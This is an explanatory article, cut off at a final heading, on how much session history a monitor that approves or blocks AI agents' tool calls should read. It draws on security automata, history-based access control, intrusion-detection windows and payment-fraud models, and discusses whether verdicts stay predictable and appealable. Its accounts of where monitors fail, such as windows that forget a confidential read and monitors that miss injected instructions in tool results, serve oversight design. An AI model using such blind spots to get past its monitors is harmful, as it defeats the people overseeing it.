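# How much session history should a monitor of AI actions use, and can its decisions still be predicted, explained and appealed?

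## What does it mean for a verdict to depend on session history?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which are functions that search a database, read a file, send an email or move money. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the model works in a loop. At each turn it receives the task and the record of its work so far, and either proposes another tool call or stops. Each proposed call is an action. The model decides as it goes which tools to call, in what order and how many times. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different routes.

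Some actions are hard to undo, so many operators place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor decides whether an action may run before it does. It can be a set of rules, a second language model or a person. Its decision on one action, called a verdict, is to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. Computer security has an older name, reference monitor, for a strict version that checks every action of a program against an explicit policy. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the reference monitor to general-purpose agents.

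A session is the run of related actions that a monitor treats as one unit, and its history is everything on record in that session before the action being judged. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) formally defines a session as a finite path from state to state, and its history as the ordered list of events along the way (tool calls, tool results, model inputs and model outputs). Engineers choose where a session starts, and that choice determines what its history can include. Under AWS's *Temporal policies*, a feature of Amazon's cloud platform for agents, a session is all the requests that carry the same session ID, which the customer's software generates.

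### One email, two histories

Suppose a customer-service agent asks to email the sentence "The limit is 5,000 dollars" to an address outside the company. In one session, the agent has read only a public help page, which gives 5,000 dollars as the standard limit for accounts of this kind. In another, it has read only a confidential customer record, which gives 5,000 dollars as the limit the company set for that customer. The two emails have the same recipient, subject line and text, but only the second discloses private information.

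Write a for the action, v for the verdict and f for the monitor's fixed rule. A history-blind check computes

v = f(a)

and has to treat the two emails alike, because its only input is the same both times. If it allows both, the second is a miss, a harmful action that got through. If it denies both, the first is a false denial, a harmless and permitted action that the monitor blocked. Closer reading of the email does not help. Kaptein and colleagues make this point about content filters, which can spot a social security number in a message but have no way to know that the agent had just been in a restricted database. A history-dependent monitor computes

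v = f(a, h)

where h is the history, and it can allow the first email and deny the second. A verdict depends on history, then, if there are two histories that give different verdicts on the same action while the rule stays as it was. That last condition matters. A monitor whose owner rewrote the rules between the two emails, or one that runs on a language model with some randomness in its output, can also give two answers to one request, for reasons that have nothing to do with h.

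Recent work on agents describes many such pairs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uploads a harmless status report to an outside site, copies a sensitive inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second. In *Agents as Software* (2026), a monitor blocks a shop's agent from refunding an order because an earlier step showed that the customer had not yet shipped the goods back. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) compares two rules for money transfers. A monitor can check "No transfer above 10 credits" from the request alone, but to check "No transfer that takes the team above 10 credits a day" it must also keep a running total. If the team has already spent 9 credits that day, the second rule allows a transfer of 1 credit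 but blocks an identical transfer a moment later.

Session history can also make a rule less strict. Tiffany and colleagues use the example task "refund the person who sent me money last week". A check without history must either let the agent send any amount to anyone or forbid all payments, because nobody knows the right name and amount until the agent looks them up. A monitor that keeps the lookup result can allow that payment and block all others.

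### None, a window, a state or the full transcript

Between f(a) and f(a, h) there is a range, because a monitor need not read all of h. Four amounts cover most designs.

With no history, the monitor is f(a) and both emails get the same verdict.

A monitor with a window reads only the most recent part of the session, measured in steps or time. AWS's temporal policies work this way. A rule might permit a share sale only if a matching approval came within the past hour, and no condition can look back more than 24 hours. The monitor has the full record of what happened inside the window and nothing from before it. If the agent opened the customer record thirty steps ago and the window is ten steps long, the monitor treats the email just as it would if the agent had opened the help page instead.

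A state is a summary that the monitor updates after each event and keeps in place of the record. The monitor computes each new state from the previous state and the latest event, and it decides the verdict from the action and the current state. For the email, the state can be a single yes-or-no label that records whether the session has read anything confidential. The label survives any number of later steps, but it holds only what its designer thought to keep. If the agent read both pages but took the $5,000 figure from the public one, the label is still set, and the monitor denies a harmless email. Sistla and colleagues deliberately accept such errors in Tether, which keeps sensitivity labels on files, because they prefer some false denials to losing track of a real flow. If a script reads one file and then writes another, the second file inherits the first one's label even when the script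 copied nothing.

The fourth amount is the full transcript, the text record of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool results. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) studies an auditor that examines the whole recorded run so far, including sub-agents, and passes or blocks a pending action before it takes effect. Such a monitor could in principle notice that the figure came from the help page. But this takes judgment about where a sentence came from, so f usually has to be a language model or a person, while a simple label needs neither. When a transcript gets very long, compaction replaces the older part with a shorter summary. The monitor then works from something closer to a state, but one that no rule-writer designed.

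A monitor that stores only a state can sometimes reach the same verdicts as one that keeps the full transcript. If a rule depends only on whether an approval has occurred, for example, one stored bit is enough. Mathematical proof can partly settle which rules a monitor can enforce with a given amount of history.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues offer the most general definition of a history-dependent policy for agents, under the slogan "policies on paths". A policy is a function

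`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

with four inputs. A is the agent's identity, including such things as its registered purpose and risk class. P is the partial path, the list of steps so far, each with its type, its input and its output. The proposed next action is `s*`, which has a type and an input but no output yet, since it has not run. Σ is the organisational state: facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which other agents have touched which data. The output is the probability that carrying out the action would violate the policy. In the simpler notation, `s*` is a, P is h, and A and Σ stay fixed in the background.

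One of the paper's sample policies fits the email example almost exactly. It gives every data source a sensitivity level. If the proposed action sends something outside the organisation, the score is the highest level accessed so far divided by the top of the scale; otherwise the score is zero. On a scale up to 10, with the help page at 0 and the customer record at 8, the two emails score 0 and 0.8. When several policies apply, the framework combines them as one minus the product of the (1 − π) terms, where π is each policy's score. A second policy that returned 0.5 would therefore raise the second email's score to 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. This is the chance of at least one violation only if violations of the policies are independent, which is probably not true of overlapping rules about the same data. A separate decision function then uses the combined score to let the action pass, pause it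 for a hint or a human approval, or block it.

The paper requires π to be deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always give identical outputs. Otherwise the same path could lead to different decisions on different runs, and an auditor could not verify a decision by re-running the log. Many people now use one language model to judge another, and the paper allows for this by treating the call to the judge as one more step on the path, whose recorded answer a deterministic rule can then read.

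They claim that ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. A permission list returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it is not. It ignores P, Σ and the content of the request, so an agent that is allowed to read the database and to send email can send email right after reading the database. They do not count instructions in the agent's prompt as a case at all, because instructions make a bad action less likely without stopping it. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) similarly describes mainstream access control as a check of each request at a single point in time.

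Kaptein and colleagues say that access control is context-free "at least in most implementations". That is fair to most deployed systems but too sweeping for the research field. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* (2014) notes that history-based access control, in which a decision depends partly on the outcome of earlier requests, has been widely studied since a seminal paper by Brewer and Nash. What Kaptein and colleagues add is less the idea of using history than its application to agents and an organisation-wide risk budget.

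The paper is also conceptual and reports no experiments. The only implementation it describes is a product from Kyvvu, a company with which two of the three authors are affiliated. The product's scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet checked against real violation rates, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five such emails would be violations. The framework provides precise terms for what a monitor reads, but no evidence on how much it should read.

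### Coverage, predictability, reproducibility and contestability

That question needs some standard of better and worse, and four properties matter.

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that the monitor stops. A monitor can reach full coverage by denying every action, so coverage means little without the number of false denials. Suppose an agent proposes a hundred emails like the one above in a month, five of them after reading a confidential record. A history-blind check that allows all hundred has zero coverage, while one that denies them all has full coverage but 95 false denials.

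Predictability is how well an affected party can tell in advance what the verdict will be. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the term for AI systems in general as the extent to which one can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. A monitor's predictability depends heavily on who is predicting. An employee who watches every step the agent takes knows more of the session history h than one who typed a question and left, and the outsider waiting for the email knows none of it.

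A decision is reproducible if running it again from its record gives the same verdict. The record must contain the action, whatever part of the history the monitor read, and the version of the rule in force at the time.

A verdict is contestable if an affected party can challenge it and have both the verdict and its consequences corrected. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, already refers to a right to contest certain automated decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish this from recourse, which is advice on how to get a better result next time. For example, "Obtain a supervisor's approval first and the email will go out" is recourse, whereas "Somebody marked that record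 confidential by mistake, so the denial was wrong" contests the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test that requires more than information. The person must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial second look, and receive an explanation and a remedy.

The last three are distinct properties, not a single one called transparency, as the email example shows. Suppose the monitor with the single label is in use, and an employee asks the agent for the account limit without saying where to look. The agent happens to open the customer record, and the monitor denies the email. The verdict is reproducible, because applying the rule to the stored label and request gives "deny" every time. But the employee could not have predicted it, because it depended on a choice the agent made out of sight. A verdict can also be predictable without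 being reproducible. An employee who saw the record open on the screen and knows the rule can confidently predict the denial, but if the company then deletes the session log, nobody can reproduce it.

Similarly, a decision can be explained without being open to appeal. The monitor might return the reason "this session has read a confidential record", which is true and clear. But if no one has the authority to check whether the record deserved its marking, or to release the email, the employee has an explanation and no way to appeal. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) make a related argument about machine-learning decisions such as loan refusals in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They argue that the standard kinds of explanation can suggest that a model errs somewhere near a person's case, but do not give sufficient grounds for overturning the decision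 in that case. An appeals process also doesn't require the monitor to use much history, since a company could run an excellent one for a check that ignores history and lets both emails out.

### The trade-off, and why it is an empirical question

More history lets the monitor distinguish cases that f(a) must treat alike. But if a piece of history can change the verdict, the employee must know it to predict the verdict, the operator must store it to reproduce the verdict, and an appeal must be able to challenge it if it is wrong. More history therefore generally makes verdicts more discriminating but harder to predict, reproduce and appeal, although this reasoning gives little indication of how large either effect is, and even the direction of the trade-off is less certain than it looks.

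In theory, extra history can't lower the best coverage a monitor could reach at a given rate of false denials, because a rule with access to h can ignore it. Real monitors don't always ignore history that makes them less accurate. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, gave one language model several monitoring tasks on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. They scored each by AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful run as more suspicious than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. On runs in which a tool result carried hostile instructions, the monitor scored 0.92 when it read only the agent's current message. When it read the whole conversation, it scored 0.52 if asked to judge the intent of the tasks taken together, and 0.985 if asked to judge only the agent's current action. On runs in which a user split a harmful goal into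 harmless-looking requests, both full-history versions did better than the current-message version, scoring 0.96 and 0.95 against 0.90. In these tests, the value of history depended on the monitor's task and the kind of harm.

How easily people can predict a monitor's verdicts also depends on its design. The rule "No outside email after reading a confidential record" depends on history, yet an employee can learn it in a minute. A language model that rates the risk of each email on its own is history-blind, but its verdicts may be much harder to guess. An operator most needs to know how often real sessions contain pairs like the two emails, which no worked example can show. A history-blind check loses little coverage if such pairs are rare, but if much of the serious harm takes that form, the check will either let it through or block a great deal of ordinary work.

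## How much history does a rule need in theory?

A check that ignores session history has to give identical emails the same verdict, however carefully its owner writes the rules. The number of errors this causes depends on how often each history occurs. Suppose an agent sends the same email 99 times after reading only public pages and once after reading a confidential record. If the check allows the email, it misses the harmful one, and if it denies the email, it blocks 99 permitted ones to stop one.

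Randomness does not help, because a check that denies this email with probability q blocks harmful and harmless copies at the same rate. If q is one half, then among 10,000 emails in the same proportions, the check would stop about 50 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly deny about 4,950 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Any other nonzero q gives the same ratio of 99 false denials to each harm stopped. Referring the emails to a person helps only if that person can look up the session, and then the decision still depends on history.

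The operator can still choose the less harmful mistake. If allowing the one harmful email does harm M and denying a harmless one does harm D, then allowing all 100 emails does harm M and denying them all does harm 99D. Denying them all is therefore better only when M is more than 99 times D, which may well be the case for a large bank transfer but not for a customer's account limit. This argument covers only actions that look the same to the monitor. If harmful emails tend to have different wording or recipients, a check that ignores history can catch some of them.

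### Security automata

The standard theory of what a monitor can do with a record of the past comes from Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far, not about what the program will do next or about other runs that might have happened instead.

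Schneider describes the rules with what he calls a security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more of which are starting states, and a set of input symbols, which stand for the steps the program can take. A transition function maps pairs of state and symbol to the next state. If a pair has no next state, the rule prohibits that step when the automaton is in that state.

The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. When the program is about to take a step, the monitor converts the step into a symbol and looks for a matching transition from the current state. If it finds one, it allows the step and the automaton moves to its new state. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program.

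The email rule has the same structure as Schneider's first example, which forbids sending messages after reading a file. It needs two states, which we can call "clean" and "exposed", and the session starts in "clean".

| Current state | Agent reads a confidential record | Agent emails an outside address | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, move to "exposed" | Allow, stay in "clean" | Allow, stay in "clean" |
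| Exposed | Allow, stay in "exposed" | No transition, so deny | Allow, stay in "exposed" |

Suppose the agent opens the help page, sends an email, opens the customer record and tries to send the email again. The first two actions leave the automaton in "clean". The third moves it to "exposed", which has no transition for the fourth, so the email is blocked. No transition leads back from "exposed" to "clean", so outside email stays blocked for the rest of the session.

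Schneider's monitor halts the whole program, whereas a monitor for agents usually denies the one action and lets the agent try something else. The automaton then stays in the same state, because the denied action never ran. Schneider also considers letting the monitor notify the program of a violation instead of halting it, and concludes that this option would not change which rules the monitor can enforce. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, study monitors that can also suppress an action or insert extra ones.

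Even with the complete record, a monitor cannot enforce every rule. Schneider proves that a monitor of this type can enforce a rule only if it is a safety property, which roughly means that the rule forbids some bad event and that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step and cannot be repaired afterwards. History-based access control falls in this class, as Basin (2012) notes, but a duty to do something does not. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block a shop's program from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program may stop. It also cannot enforce a deadline in seconds, because time keeps passing after the program is halted.

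Rules about the flow of information also fall outside the class, which matters more for the email example. Whether a secret influenced a message depends partly on what the message would have been in other possible runs, where the secret was different. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that they can check on a single run. "No outside email after a confidential read" is one such rule, so it also blocks some harmless emails. Even the full transcript of one run allows only a good guess about where a figure came from.

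### The smallest state that works

An automaton with two states stores one bit, however long the session gets. For any rule, two histories can share a state if, and only if, every possible sequence of later actions should get the same verdicts after both. The smallest possible number of states is the number of groups left once all histories that can share a state are grouped together. This is the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result about finite automata, applied to monitors.

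The email rule divides histories into two groups, those that include a confidential read and those that do not. It treats an outside email differently in each group, so the minimum is 2.

The rule "at most three refunds" shows why the test has to cover every continuation and not only the next action. The monitor should allow the next refund whether the agent has already issued one or two. But if the agent requests two more, the monitor should allow both if it has issued one and only the first if it has issued two. Histories with zero, one, two and three refunds all differ in this way, so the rule needs 4 states.

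If refunds are made in whole dollars and may total at most $500 per session, the monitor must track the exact total, because a $300 refund is allowed after $200 in earlier refunds but not after $201. The monitor therefore needs at least 501 states, one for each total from $0 to $500. The minimum would fall to 11 if every refund were a multiple of $50, and rise to 50,001 if refunds could be made in single cents.

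Tracking these states takes little memory. A monitor can store one of 4 states in two bits, one of 501 in nine bits and one of 50,001 in sixteen. A single automaton for all three rules would need at most 2 × 4 × 501 = 4,008 states, many of which can't occur, but nobody has to draw it. Schneider recommends keeping separate variables and separate small automata, and rejecting a step if any automaton rejects it. A limit of three refunds for each of 1,000 customers needs 1,000 counters, which fit in 250 bytes.

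Some rules need memory that grows with the session. "Never refund the same order twice" requires a list of all the orders refunded so far. Schneider gives the example of a rule that some value must at every step equal the sum of all its earlier values, which needs a running total with no upper limit. He still expected practical security policies to need only modest storage, as those in use at the time did.

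A summary must also contain enough information for the monitor to update it. Suppose a monitor for the three-refund rule stores only whether the agent may make another refund. The stored answer is yes after zero, one or two refunds. After the next refund, it should stay yes in the first two cases and change to no in the third, but the monitor cannot distinguish these cases from the stored answer alone. Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, states the general condition that if two histories have the same summary, they must still have the same summary after any one event is added to both.

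### Small histories in access control

Computer security has used such rules for decades. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised one from British finance, where an analyst must not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. The paper groups files by company, and companies by line of business. An analyst may open a file unless they have already opened files of a different company in the same line of business. A new analyst can therefore open any file. After opening Oil Company A's files, they can still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. If they had opened Oil Company B's files first, they would have lost access to Oil Company A's instead.

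Brewer and Nash record who has opened what in a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. The monitor needs less information than this table holds. If there are three lines of business with three companies in each, it needs only a record of which company, if any, the analyst has chosen in each line. That gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states, or six bits per analyst.

"The Chinese Wall Security Policy" also considers whether Bell–LaPadula, the leading military model of the time, could do the same job with fixed labels on people and files. An administrator could assign each analyst one company per line of business in advance, which makes 27 possible combinations in this example, but the analysts would lose their free choice. Fixed labels also cause a harder problem when a colleague falls ill and a manager wants to move an analyst to a different company in the same line. The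 labels show which files the analyst may open but not which ones they have opened, so nobody can tell whether the move is safe. A monitor of AI actions that ignores history has the same problem. Using history has a drawback too, because a series of permitted choices can leave work that nobody may do. If all the analysts have chosen Oil Company A, none of them can take on Oil Company B.

*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) describes Deeds, a monitor for programs that web browsers download from strangers and run. One of its rules lets a program read local files only if it has not opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has not read a local file. To apply this rule, the monitor needs only two yes-or-no variables, which record whether the program has read a local file and whether it has opened a connection. The rule never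 lets both become true, so there are only 3 states. Without history, the browser would have to forbid at least one of the two activities to every stranger's program, including harmless programs that need only that activity.

Speed was one reason to keep the state small. Edjlali and colleagues cite a measurement that common Java programs made roughly 30,000 calls per second of processor time across the boundaries where a monitor might have to check them, and they thought simple logging would probably be too slow. Counters, yes-or-no variables or lists were enough for every policy they considered. When they repeatedly opened and closed files with ten copies of a policy active, the checks added less than 5% to the running time. That is good evidence that checking a small state takes little time, but the experiment didn't measure how many harmful programs such rules would stop.

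A history can also include requests that the monitor refused. *Caching and Auditing in the RPPM Model* extends an access-control model to store a mark for each past "allow" and "deny". A rule can use these marks to enforce separation of duty, for example by preventing the employee who adds a supplier to the accounts from also approving that supplier's invoices. The same marks can serve as an audit record.

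Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), keep track of which pieces of code have run, rather than which sensitive requests they made. Java and Microsoft's .NET platform checked only the code on the call stack, which means the code currently running and whatever is waiting for it to finish. Suppose a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete, and the plug-in returns the name of a password file. By the time of the deletion the plug-in has finished and left the stack, so the check ignores it. Abadi and Fournet instead keep one variable, the current rights R. Whenever a piece of code with rights S runs, the system updates it:

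R_new = R_old ∩ S

The symbol ∩ means that only the rights in both sets are kept. After the plug-in has run, R no longer includes the right to delete files, so the monitor denies the deletion. With k possible rights, the state takes k bits, however many pieces of code have run. Trusted code can restore lost rights, but only through an explicit instruction, so auditors know where to look when something goes wrong.

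This variable records which code has run but not what that code affected. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives an example of the false denials that result. A program calls an untrusted component that only prints a start-up message, and then opens a file for writing. The history-based monitor refuses to open the file, although the message had no effect on it. If the programmer swaps the two calls, the program works. The paper proposes attaching rights to each value and checking only the code that influenced the operation. This needs much more state than a single variable, but it removes false denials that would remain however much detail the monitor kept about the order of calls.

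### When order does not matter

The Chinese Wall rule depends on which files an analyst has opened, but not on when or in what order. Fong calls this kind of record a shallow history. The monitor's state is the set H of past accesses. When the monitor allows an access a, it adds a to H, so a repeated access leaves H unchanged. Fong shows that several well-known rules need only a shallow history, including one from Edjlali and colleagues that treats a program as a browser, an editor or a command shell according to what it has done so far.

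He then proves that some rules need the order of actions. Take four actions a, b, c and d, and a rule that permits only the sequences abcd and badc, or their beginnings. After ab the next action must be c, and after ba it must be d. The set is {a, b} in both cases, so a monitor with a shallow history can't distinguish them. A more practical example is a rule that a report may go out only if a supervisor has approved it since the last edit. "Edit, then approve" and "approve, then edit" contain the same two events, but the report may go out only after the first sequence.

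The report rule needs only one bit of memory, to record whether an approval has come since the last edit. A shallow history over 20 kinds of action can take more than a million values, yet it can't enforce the rule. What a monitor stores can therefore matter more than how much it stores. Fong ranks classes of rules by the information they need, from rules that need no history to rules that may need the full record, but some of the classes in between can't be ranked against each other. For example, checks based on the call stack and checks based on shallow history can each enforce some rules that the other cannot.

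The result also depends on how the designer defines an event. Fong notes that if every event includes its position in the sequence, even an unordered set of events contains the whole ordered record. Similarly, a shallow history can count refunds if each one has its own number, but not if they all appear as the same event, "refund".

### What a fixed window forgets

With a fixed window, the state is the list of the last k events. If an agent has 20 kinds of action and the window is ten steps, there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible lists. The monitor still can't reliably enforce the email rule, which needs only two states. Once the confidential read is more than k steps old, the window can be identical to one from a session without the read. A longer window makes this failure rarer, and storing one bit that records whether the read has happened prevents it.

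A window is enough for other rules. "No more than three refunds in any hour" needs only the past hour, and "every payment must directly follow a balance check" needs only the previous step. But a confidential record is normally just as confidential an hour after the agent read it, so an operator who puts a time limit on the email rule to make it fit a window has changed the rule.

Past research on intrusion detection tested how long a window of history a detector needs. A detector called stide, from the University of New Mexico, monitored the requests that a program makes to its operating system, such as to open a file or allocate memory. It moved a fixed-length window along the list of requests and treated any sequence that had never been recorded during normal operation as a sign of attack. Experiments had shown that a window of six requests worked well, but nobody had a good explanation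 for the number.

*Why 6?* (Tan and Maxion, 2002) found that the window length needed depends on the data. The window has to be at least as long as the shortest sequence in the attack data that never occurs in the normal data although all its shorter parts do. Suppose the normal data contain "A, B" and "B, C" but never "A, B, C". Detecting "A, B, C" in an attack then takes a window of at least three, because both of its pairs are familiar. With different attacks, the minimum could be four or forty.

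We therefore can't infer from the number six how many steps a monitor of AI agents should read. Besides, stide looked for unusual sequences and had no rule for identifying harmful ones. For a monitor of AI agents too, the window must be long enough to include whatever separates the harmful case from the harmless one, and an operator often can't know that length in advance. Eskin, Lee and Stolfo, in *Modeling System Calls for IDS*, got markedly better detection by letting the window's length vary and estimating good lengths from the training data. A very long window creates a problem for a detector that learns from examples, because more harmless sequences look new. With 20 kinds of request, there are 400 possible pairs but 64 million possible sequences of six, so a log of normal activity covers a much smaller share of the longer sequences.

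### Rules with no known small state

All these results assume that somebody has already written the rule in terms of events and states. Schneider warns that writing it this way is difficult even for simple rules. An automaton that forbids sending after reading works only if its designer has identified every way to send a message and every way to read a file, and a large system may have many of both. For the email rule, someone must also decide which records are confidential, but once people have settled these points, the rule needs one bit of memory.

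The question "Does this action fit what the user asked for?" is much harder to put in this form. Suppose a user writes, "Book Dana's usual hotel for the conference, unless her plans have changed, and keep it cheap." The agent finds an old email that names the hotel. Later it reads a calendar entry that moves Dana's arrival by a day, then proposes to pay for two nights somewhere else. Whether that payment fits the request depends on the wording of the request, the email, the calendar entry and the prices the agent found. A designer choosing in advance what the monitor should store would have little reason to pick those details over hundreds of others.

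Under the merging test, two histories can share a state only if every later action should get the same verdict after both. For almost any two different requests, some action fits the first but not the second, so the number of states grows with the number of different things people can ask for. Tool results and later corrections from the user multiply that number further.

This doesn't prove that no small state exists. Some requests do reduce to one, as when "refund the person who sent me money last week" becomes a single name and amount after the agent has looked them up. But someone or something has to interpret the request first, and nobody has a general method for doing so that fits in a table of transitions. Today's rule engines for agents, and research designs that use labels or learned automata, handle the parts that people can specify in advance. For the rest, keeping the full transcript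 is safe in the sense that the monitor never merges histories it should keep separate. That is why some monitors read the transcript and have a language model or a person compare the request with the action.

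## What do payment-fraud and login checks gain from a longer history?

Banks have long had to judge whether a payment fits the customer, which is similar to the question about Dana's hotel. Nobody can write the answer as a table of transitions, so fraud systems learn it from past payments. Banks later find out how often these systems were right. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the bank may reverse it, which is called a chargeback, and record the payment as fraud. These records, called labels, make it possible to measure how much a longer history improves fraud detection.

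### From past payments to a score

Most fraud systems start with aggregates, which are counts and sums over a time window, such as the number of payments in the past hour or the total spent in the past week. Each aggregate reduces the window to one number, which the scoring model uses instead of the individual payments.

Suppose a customer usually makes one card payment a day, of about $30, and now makes another $30 payment. She has made no other payment in the past hour, but in the 23 hours before that she made five, worth $870 in all. On each of the six days before that, she made her usual single payment. These invented numbers give three different pictures of the same payment:

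| Window | Payments, with this one | Total | Her usual total | Total ÷ usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hour | 1 | $30 | $30 (in an hour when she pays at all) | 1 |
| Last day | 6 | $900 | $30 | 30 |
| Last week | 12 | $1,080 | $210 | about 5 |

If the bank flags any total above ten times the usual one, only the one-day window raises a flag. The one-hour window is too short to include the burst of spending, and the one-week window dilutes it with six ordinary days. A longer window is therefore not always better for a single total, and fraud systems usually compute totals over several windows. The "usual" column also depends on a much longer history. If the bank's records show that she spent just as heavily in the same week last December, she is probably buying presents again.

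Aggregates lose the order and detail of the payments. The $870 could be a fridge and four coffees, or five similar payments within ten minutes. A sequence model processes the payments one by one, with their amounts, times and merchants, and learns which patterns tend to come before fraud. *FraudTransformer* (Aminian, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequence model, built at the bank HSBC and several universities, that uses both the order of payments and the uneven time gaps between them.

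### What the newest payment models gain

Several payment firms have published sequence models since 2025. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model that reads up to 512 of a card's past payments, which covers more than two years for most cardholders. It scored 111% higher than the system in use on Visa's in-house measure of how well a model detects abnormal payments. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for the digital bank Revolut, trained on up to 6,500 events per customer, including app use and messages as well as payments. The largest version's recall, the share of fraud it caught, was 65% higher than that of a model built only for fraud. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that were fraud, was 17% higher.

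*TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model at the payment company Ant International had a loss rate 37.9% lower than the previous system's while intervening in the same share of payments. Stripe also has a model of this kind, but *TransactionGPT* (Dou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the public information about it as vague or incomplete.

In all these comparisons, the new models differ from the old ones in design and training as well as in how much history they read. At Visa, design accounts for much of the gain. Yeh and colleagues replaced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network. With the same histories, the gain over the production system fell from 111% to 44%. Neither Visa nor Revolut reports how much worse its model would have performed with a lower limit on history.

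### Tests that change the history

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, gives a cleaner comparison of some history with none. Three language models rated the risk of 16,140 payments, 813 of them fraudulent. Each model rated the payments first with no other information about the customer's behaviour, then with up to 15 of the customer's recent payments and a short summary that included counts for the last 10 and 30 minutes.

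| Model | Share of payments blocked, without → with history | Change in precision (percentage points) | Change in recall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.3% → 8.6% | +6.7 | +6.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 9.7% → 5.1% | +17.1 | +5.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2% → 6.0% | +7.1 | +26.6 |

With history, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 caught more fraud while blocking fewer payments, so stricter blocking can't explain their gains. Sonnet 4.6 caught far more fraud, partly because it blocked nearly three times as many payments, but a larger share of the payments it blocked were also fraudulent. About 36% of the payments came from customers with no earlier payments on record, so history could not help with those.

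Aggregates of past payments captured much of the same information as the recent payments themselves. A conventional machine-learning model with more than 100 inputs, including these aggregates, did about as well overall as Sonnet 4.6 with recent payments. Sonnet's recall was 5 points higher and its precision 0.9 points lower. Among customers with at least three earlier payments, the share of fraud losses Sonnet prevented was 33 points higher. But these customers may differ from newcomers in other ways, so the larger lead does not show how much two or three more payments in one customer's history would help.

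Tan and colleagues also tested Sonnet with the wrong customer's history. For customers with at least three earlier payments, it blocked 1.9% of payments with no history, 4.5% with the right history and 60.6% with another customer's. Only about 4% of these payments were fraudulent, so with the wrong history it must have blocked at least 59% of the legitimate ones.

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has compared several lengths of history for predicting unpaid debt, though not fraud. The model in *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) predicts whether a customer will be seriously late on a payment six months later. Its accuracy rose each time its room for transactions increased, from roughly 40 to 80 to 150, and the larger of two versions gained more from the longer histories.

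In a smaller experiment in the same paper, cutting the history from 81 transactions to 28 lowered the model's AUC (here, a measure of how well it tells defaulters from customers who pay) by 0.36%, and cutting it to 18 lowered AUC by 0.45%. For comparison, the bank's full model beat its predecessor by only 1.25%. The ten transactions between 18 and 28 added about 0.009 points each, and the 53 between 28 and 81 added about 0.007 each, so the gains had hardly begun to flatten.

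Fraud can be expected to differ because money trouble builds up over months and follows the seasons, while a thief may empty an account within an hour. Dou and colleagues tested a Visa model on detecting abnormal payments, using sequences of only eight payments. A model that read a single payment, along with about 400 inputs designed by specialists, beat the production system by 7.7%. A plain sequence model with the same inputs and all eight payments beat it by 7.3%, so the extra payments added nothing. They helped only after the team found a better way to combine them with the specialist inputs, which raised the gain to 19.2%, or 22.5% when a language model was also used. The specialist inputs probably already summarise earlier payments, as such inputs usually do. Without the specialist inputs, the plain sequence model scored 87% below the production system.

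Dou and colleagues also found that performance did not suffer when they restricted how far back the model could look within the sequence, and they suspect that long memory does not help with this task. Eight payments are too few to determine whether they are right. These tests show that a little recent history helps a lot, but they do not show when adding more stops helping to catch fraud.

Older studies had the same difficulty. Whitrow and colleagues reported in 2009 that aggregating past transactions improved card-fraud detection in many cases but not all, and that the length of the window had a large effect. In 2018, Jurgovsky and colleagues compared an LSTM, which reads transactions in sequence, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) reports that reading the sequence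 gave only a small improvement, for face-to-face payments. Visa's later comparison of designs suggests that the improvement was small partly because the LSTM was weak.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) kept the sequence at five payments but let some networks also read payments made after the one being checked. These networks scored up to 0.160 on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.126 for the LSTM. A monitor that has to decide before an action runs can't use later events, but a person reviewing the case afterwards can.

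### Which records to keep

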